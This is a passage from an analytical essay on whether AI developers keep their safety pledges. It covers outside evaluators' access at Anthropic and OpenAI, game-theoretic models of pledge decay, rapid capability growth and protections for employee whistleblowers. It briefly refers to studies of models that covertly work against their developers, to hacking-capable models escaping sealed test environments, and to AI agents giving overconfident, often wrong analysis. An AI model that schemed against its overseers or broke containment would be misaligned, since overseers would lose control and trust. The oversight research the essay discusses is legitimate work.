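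Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

A separate METR project shows that a reviewer with access can learn much that the public may not get to see. METR spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded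 that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published text.

METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of carrying out its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, though withholding the details also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. Readers have to trust METR on the details, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic.

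OpenAI's arrangements are weaker. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four evaluators:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
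- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

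The evaluators won some useful rights. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research may also explain its limits in public, as it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under these terms, a company can still withhold evidence, but the evaluators can disclose that it did.

The choice of what to evaluate is a bigger problem for judging adherence than the amount of access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the job Amodei had described and Altman had agreed to match. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which asks only for an independent evaluator of the company's controls. If so, OpenAI is keeping the weaker promise it made in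 late September but not the stronger one it made two weeks earlier. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Outside researchers also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers acknowledged the problem in their own report.

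With enough time, evaluators could help to estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents in its records, outside evaluators search the same records and find 15, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The evaluators have found half of the company's incidents, so they have probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method works only if the two searches are independent. If both teams use the same monitoring software, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

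### Do companies neglect what nobody can check?

Poor measurement arguably hides adherence without reducing it. A developer whose leaders fear an AI catastrophe has a reason to prevent one even if nobody is watching. Anthropic, for example, admitted that it ran a round of tests late, a delay outsiders would hardly have noticed. Good measurement doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since Responsible Care did not work even with the emissions register.

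The opposite view is that a busy company first cuts whatever nobody can check. In the repeated game, a breach that the other firms never discover makes k infinite. The condition for keeping the pledge, δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, then fails for any δ below 1, so a firm would keep the pledge only if it had other reasons to. In a related argument, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom wrote in 1991 that when an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, rewarding that task draws effort away from the other. Schools that reward teachers for test results, for example, may get less teaching of material that isn't on the test.

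An AI developer faces the same choice when it decides whether its engineers should finish a report due on 31 December or make sure that every test environment is properly sealed. Journalists will notice a late report. The seals matter more, but outsiders learn about them only after a failure, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had such failures in 2026. These failures fit the pessimistic view but don't prove it, because models that are good at hacking are difficult to contain even when a company tries hard.

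Whether a company keeps a promise when outsiders can't measure the result probably depends on how hard the promise is to keep. If a precaution takes little time or money and the company's leaders believe in it, they will probably take it even when no one is watching, and the lack of measurement only means they get no credit for it. If the precaution would delay a product while rivals move ahead, a manager can easily conclude that a shorter test is good enough, and no outsider will know enough to disagree. The White House accord could make this worse, because its first deadlines are for visible steps such as hiring an auditor, and meeting them takes staff and attention away from safeguards that have no deadline.

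Evaluators could counter this by choosing what to inspect without telling the company beforehand. They could check only some of the work, as a tax authority audits only some returns, because the company wouldn't know where it could do less without being caught. METR's broad access at Anthropic might allow unannounced checks of this kind. OpenAI's engagements each begin with an agreed scope, so the company knows in advance which parts of its work the evaluators will examine.

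## Does fast progress in AI wear pledges down sooner?

Chemical plants change slowly, so a pollution pledge written in 1989 still made sense in 1996 for most of the plants King and Lenox measured. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year, so its pledges soon apply to systems that nobody had seen when it made those pledges.

### How fast is AI changing?

OpenAI's safety framework has two main levels of danger. A model at the High level could make an existing route to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open a new route. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and first designated one Critical about seven months later, on 1 September. Both labels are the company's own judgements, and if it applied the High label early, the actual gap was shorter.

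New models appear faster still. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Companies also use models they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in an article carried by KSL that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

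The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, it doubled about every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every four months, that shifts the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by about five months, which is longer than the gap between many models. A company and its critics could therefore disagree in good faith about whether its newest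 model had crossed a time-horizon threshold.

Equal multiples in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express reports that the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's fair objection that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training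 run, and that adjusting for this lowers the figure to about 1.4. METR said that evidence Anthropic had redacted made it more confident in the higher figure.

The benchmarks may exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the real research tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than METR's chart implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Part of that rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Even so, few industrial codes have covered a technology that changes this much in seven months.

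### How could speed lower adherence?

Safeguards take time to build, so a model can reach the capability threshold that requires them before they are ready. Suppose better security takes a year to install and the relevant capability doubles every four months. The capability doubles three times in that year, so to finish in time the company has to start when its models are at one-eighth of the threshold. If the doubling time falls to two months, it has to start at one sixty-fourth, when the danger looks remote and the expense is hard to justify.

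Something like this may have happened at Anthropic in November 2026. Its scaling policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its study. A company crosses the threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez says that by that point Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

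Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at less than 2, and METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in a filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not say what it would do in response, only that it was evaluating the implications.

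It isn't clear which of the planned safeguards were still missing, so this is not proof of a broken promise. But later that month Amodei delayed the next model's training partly to improve the security of its weights, which suggests that he didn't think the existing security was good enough for that model. Anthropic deserves some credit for counting expected models, because declaring early that a threshold has been met gives a company time to catch up. Only a day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If they had crossed it, the warning came almost four months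 late.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Suppose one model solves 20 of 40 test tasks, its successor solves 38 and the next one solves all 40. The newest model might be slightly better than the second or vastly better, and the scores can't show which. Researchers call such a test saturated. According to *wunan's shortform*, a forum post, Anthropic reported in one of its system cards (the documents that developers publish with a new model) that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR have the same difficulty, and the full title of their *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

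A company without a good test has to rely on judgement. Anthropic's February risk report drew on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR (2026) objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Without a good test, a company can carry out every step of its policy and still not know whether it has crossed the threshold.

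Evaluators can write harder tests. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models still failed some of them badly. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. But if a policy defines a threshold by an old test, somebody has to rewrite the threshold for the new one, which gives the company a chance to loosen it.

Evaluators also have less time to finish before the next model arrives. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. When METR's review of the August risk report came out on 5 November, Anthropic had already finished training at least two models newer than those in the report.

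The clearest case of shorter testing dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true of tests a computer can run by itself, but automation is less help to an outside expert who needs time to find an unfamiliar danger.

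Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by Amodei. According to the same account, Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is less than a fifth of the time METR spent at Anthropic, although METR was studying a whole research programme rather than one model.

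Waiting also costs a fast-growing company a larger share of its revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If growth continued at that rate, a six-week setback would leave revenue about 25% lower at every later date. For a chemical company growing by 5% a year, the same setback would leave revenue about 0.6% lower. Anthropic's real loss would be smaller, because it can keep selling its existing models and no company grows twelvefold a year for long.

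Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 under its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of which are for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Unless it draws on investors' money, its revenue must keep growing very quickly to cover these payments.

Competition also makes pledges harder to keep. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI. The end of Anthropic's pause commitment is the best-documented case of competition changing a pledge, since the company itself gave competition as the reason. Companies don't always give in to this pressure, however. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, Anthropic also told investors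 that it had limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities and may have lost revenue by doing so.

### How could speed raise adherence?

Frequent releases give outsiders more chances to catch a breach. If each check has a 30% chance of finding it, a company that is checked once a year has a 70% chance of going undetected that year. With six checks, the chance falls to about 12%. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, because repeating an inadequate test will keep missing the same breach.

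Criticism also arrives sooner. King and Lenox published their study of Responsible Care eleven years after the code began, when many of the managers who had signed up to it had presumably moved on. METR published its objections to Anthropic's February report in early May. When Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed the acceleration threshold, its current policy was only about four months old, too recent for anyone to plausibly claim to have forgotten the promise. METR had published its findings five days before the declaration. On the same day as METR's publication, McCandlish said that Anthropic would report where it stood against its policy and announce new safety measures, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The timing doesn't show that METR caused the declaration, because Anthropic had already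 warned that it was close to the threshold.

Companies can also act on a warning soon after it comes. OpenAI says that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face attack in July. This is the company's own count of effort and doesn't show whether the work made the models safer, but it suggests that interest in safety was growing.

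### What does speed do to the repeated game?

In the repeated game described earlier, five firms that catch a shirker after one round can sustain a pledge if δ, the weight they put on the next round, is at least 0.80. Fast progress affects δ in two opposite ways. Let g be the growth in the stakes per round, h the chance that one firm gains a lasting lead and the game ends, and r the interest rate. The stakes are 1 + g times as large in the next round, there is a 1 − h chance that the round takes place, and dividing by 1 + r converts its value into today's money:

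δ = (1 + g)(1 − h) / (1 + r)

Suppose g is 10% and r is 2%. If h is 10%, δ is 0.97 and the firms can cooperate. If h is 30%, δ drops to 0.75, and each firm does better by shirking.

| Growth in stakes per round (g) | Highest h for five firms, detection after one round | Highest h, detection after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 5% |
| 10% | 26% | 14% |
| 25% | 35% | 24% |

Growth helps sustain pledges because a firm that breaks its pledge today gives up a share of larger gains later. A winner-takes-all race weakens them, since a firm that expects the race to end soon has little reason to protect its reputation.

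The stakes in AI are growing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate so far in 2026, or about 19% a month. But revenue is not the same as the value of public trust, and the formula holds only if the reward for shirking grows no faster than the reward for keeping the pledge. The formula also requires growth to slow eventually, because the sums behind it become infinite once δ reaches 1.

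People disagree sharply about how long an AI developer can keep a lead. Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests nobody stays ahead for long. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up looked smaller when compared with other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. Cotra is more worried that a lead could compound. If AI speeds up research, the resulting models speed it up further, and a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

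A forecast can be alarming without making cooperation impossible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Rodriguez, thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year. Suppose that this would end the game and that the risk is the same every month. Then

h = 1 − (2/3)^(1/12) ≈ 3.3% a month

Leaving out growth and interest, δ is 0.967. Five firms can then keep the pledge as long as they catch a shirker within six months, because 0.967^6 is above 0.80. If the yearly chance were one in two, they would need to catch a shirker in less than four months. The delays of up to three or four months in the 2026 incidents would be short enough in the first case and borderline in the second.

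This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that shirking doesn't help a firm win the race. A developer might skip its safeguards precisely to gain a lasting lead. Each new model may also give some developer another chance to gain that lead. If so, h depends on the number of releases rather than the number of months, and faster releases make the same delay in detection more damaging.

### Do companies neglect their pledges or outgrow them?

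A pledge ordinarily decays when a company could still keep it but gradually stops making the effort. Fast progress in AI can instead leave a company working as hard as before on a pledge that no longer fits the technology.

Part of Anthropic's policy seems to have followed this pattern. The original policy had tiers of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, and the company was supposed to have the next tier ready before its models needed it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for the fourth tier. It later abandoned the practice of specifying safeguards two levels ahead, which it called "overly rigid". But it kept the third-tier protections it had already built. A company that was just losing interest would more likely have weakened those first, because they cost money every day.

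Fast progress in AI is a weak justification for other changes to pledges. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or to get board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Faster progress wouldn't make either promise obsolete. The argument that rivals might overtake a company also doesn't depend on its safeguards being out of date. People already knew in 2023 that AI was moving quickly, so a company making promises about future models could have planned for it.

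Whether a company is neglecting a promise depends on whether it had the knowledge and money to keep it. If nobody knows how to build the required safeguard, the company can't keep its promise, and punishing it won't produce the safeguard. If the company knows how but would rather release the model sooner, it is neglecting the promise, even if it rewrites the policy first. Both were partly true when Anthropic ended its pause commitment, because it didn't know how to meet some of its future standards but could still have paused.

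Inspectors can catch a company neglecting a promise, but when advances in AI are going to make a promise outdated, someone has to revise it before that happens. It would be better if that person did not work for the company, which might otherwise use the revision to drop promises that are merely inconvenient.

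## Do employees hold AI companies to their pledges?

An AI company's engineers see far more than outside evaluators, who see only what the company agrees to show them. The engineers also have some power over their employer, because few people can do their work and rivals are eager to hire them. Many joined because they worry about where AI is heading. They could therefore enforce the company's safety pledges, whereas Responsible Care had no enforcer.

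Employees can hold an AI company to a pledge only if someone on the staff notices that the company is breaking it, is willing to object, and can do so without wrecking their career. The company then has to change what it does.

### How often do insiders expose wrongdoing elsewhere?

Employees uncover a sizeable share of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it, who was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. Employees exposed 17% of cases, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The employees' true share may be higher, because the researchers could not always tell when an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist.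 But the study covers only frauds that came out, so it can't measure how often employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

Dyck and colleagues studied 27 employees who spoke up, about four in ten of whom hid their identity. Among those whose names came out, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15–30% of what the government recovers, and three people in the sample received at least $35 million each. Such claims are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had led more employees to expose fraud, though their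 data covered only about two years under that law.

Auditors also had reason to keep quiet. Half of those that exposed a client's fraud lost the client that year, more than three times the rate for auditors that did not expose their clients' fraud. The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord may have the same incentive to keep quiet.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, but at least 87% seemed to have had moral reasons for speaking, so people do come forward without a reward. Beri and Baker acknowledge that famous cases are probably not typical. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for most industries, but an AI company may have replaced the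 model in question by then.

Neither study isolates the nuclear or chemical industry, but the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut shows what an insider can achieve with a regulator's help. George Galatis, an engineer there, discovered in 1992 that the plant had routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into the storage pool at once, which its licence did not allow. After raising the problem with his managers for years, he petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1995, and *Time* put the story on its cover the following March. By the end of that month all three reactors had stopped running, though not all for this reason, and none restarted before 1998. No American regulator has clear authority to take a model out of service if an employee of an AI company reports a comparable breach of its safety framework.

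### Do staff know when a company breaks a pledge?

Employees sometimes see a breach, or something close to one, long before outsiders could. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A year earlier it had promised the White House that it would test its models, but not for how long, so even employees who saw the tests could not have proved that it broke this promise.

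Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had a clearer promise to cite. Sam Altman had promised outside auditors access like an employee's, but in Balesni's last week at the company in 2026, he saw auditors bargaining for small improvements in their access. In a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni recalled that he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and that nobody had a good answer. The public pledge gave him something to cite in an internal argument, though he didn't win the argument.

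Employees can't report what nobody at the company has noticed, such as the break-ins that Anthropic discovered only when it searched its old test runs.

It also matters how many people know. Suppose that each person who knows about a breach has a 2% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the company restricts the information to five people, the chance that anyone speaks falls to about 10%. If fear lowers each of the 50 people's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance that anyone does drops to about 40%. In reality colleagues influence one another, so one resignation may encourage several more, or one dismissal may silence a team. AI companies have good reasons to restrict information about how they build their models, but the same restrictions make it easier to hide a broken promise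 and to guess who reported it.

### Are they willing to object?

AI employees have shown that they have power when they act together, but they have not used it to defend a safety pledge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety promise, so the employees were not rejecting one, but they did overrule the board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

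Owning shares in the company can make employees cautious even when nobody threatens them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves when they talk to a reviewer, particularly if they all gain from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000 if an embarrassing disclosure cut the share price by 5%.

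Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up his shares two months before any would have vested. His post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. But Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was warning about where competition would lead and did not report a broken pledge.

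Most of the staff who want AI to slow down have appealed to governments rather than to their employers. The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" urged Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatories at leading AI companies, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Signing probably took less courage than most whistleblowing, since Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

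Staff also disagree about which promises are worth keeping. Holden Karnofsky and Drake Thomas, who both worked at Anthropic, preferred its policy without the pause commitment. Employees who think a pledge was a mistake are unlikely to risk their jobs to defend it.

### Can they object safely?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws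 didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

Employees still risked dismissal after the gag was removed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

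OpenAI fired three more safety staff around the start of October. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and had been asking companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Jasmine Wang had helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

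On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher helping METR, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

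OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It claimed that the breach went beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). All three deny leaking anything. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and not in writing, was the way he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job (post reprinted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked months earlier for that access to be removed, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

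Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can enforce its secrecy rules whatever the rule-breakers' views on safety, and model designs are worth protecting. Either way, remaining employees will be wary if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the fear he describes is what one would expect.

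Such fear would make embedded evaluators less useful, because evaluators depend partly on what staff tell them. Even when employees speak frankly, the public may not learn what they said. Apollo Research, for example, can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

### What do the law and company policies protect?

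California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap that the 2024 letter described. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that preceded the law, cited the letter and noted that existing protections are generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public-sector ones. Under SB 53, a large developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on their reports, according to the text published by FindLaw. The developer may not punish them for reporting such a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over the problem.

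The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The danger must also be catastrophic, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) describes as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw that a test agent would break into one company's servers might not qualify.

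An employee who reports a broken pledge may be better protected than one who reports a danger. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California already protected workers who report violations of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that these existing protections therefore cover any employee who reports that a developer has violated its framework. But if the company has already deleted the promise from its framework, there is no violation to report, so the law helps employees enforce only the current text.

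These protections cover reports to managers and officials, but most of the AI cases became known through the press or social media. Officials also need to understand what employees tell them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* notes that the attorney general's office would have to judge, for instance, whether a model had escaped its developer's control, and that the office planned to hire an AI expert.

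No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A draft House bill described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* would also protect whistleblowers, but it would override state laws on model development for three years, which could remove the state duties whose violations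 employees would report.

Grassley's bill offers no reward, which may limit its effect if AI employees respond to incentives as healthcare workers did. A reward based on fines would add little incentive, because the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. Even a 30% share would be $300,000, about a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk.

Companies have their own policies on whistleblowing. Microsoft lets employees report concerns about its safety framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, which helped it score 75% for "speak-up culture" in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The score reflects the framework's promises, which employees may not trust. Anonymity can also fail to protect them. In a July 2026 letter, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), Senator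 Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had fired two anonymous whistleblowers who had spoken to the Senate about child safety.

### Do companies change what they do?

| Date | What employees did | Did they allege a broken safety pledge? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Most OpenAI staff threatened to leave | No | The company reinstated Altman |
| May 2024 | Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms | No | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
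| June 2024 | 13 people signed "A Right to Warn" | No | California protected some whistleblowers in 2025 |
| July 2024 | OpenAI staff described rushed tests to a newspaper | More or less | Testing time reportedly shrank further by April 2025 |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" | No | Chief executives endorsed the idea |
| September 2026 | Coxon resigned from Anthropic | No | Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators |
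| October 2026 | Three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to honour that promise | They feared one | OpenAI signed narrower agreements |

Employees clearly changed OpenAI's conduct in the first two cases. Each time, they wanted something specific that OpenAI could do within days without giving a rival an advantage. A demand to keep a costly safety pledge is much harder to grant.

Coxon's resignation may also have changed conduct, though by prompting a new pledge rather than enforcing an old one. Amodei called for embedded evaluators days later, and METR's staff were working inside Anthropic by mid-October. But Coxon was reacting partly to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which was already putting pressure on the companies. KSL also reported that some critics thought the chief executives were courting investors before listing their shares.

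The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, and the researchers' public letter may have made it harder for the company not to. All three still regard the agreements as a retreat from what Altman promised.

Employees who quit in protest lose their access and their say in the next decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes a run of departures from OpenAI's safety leadership in 2024 and 2025, including Lilian Weng and John Schulman, a co-founder who led its alignment work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left his post as head of the team responsible for catastrophic risks weeks before a LinkedIn post revealed it. The day after that post, OpenAI published the version of its framework that let it relax its requirements if a rival did. The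 departures may have had causes other than protest, but they did not prevent the change.

Schulman went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. When worried staff can move so easily, they may gather at one company and leave fewer people to object at the others. Even at Anthropic, worried staff did not save the pause commitment. Staff pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026, since some employees had asked about a halt, but the company attributed the delay to unfinished safeguards.

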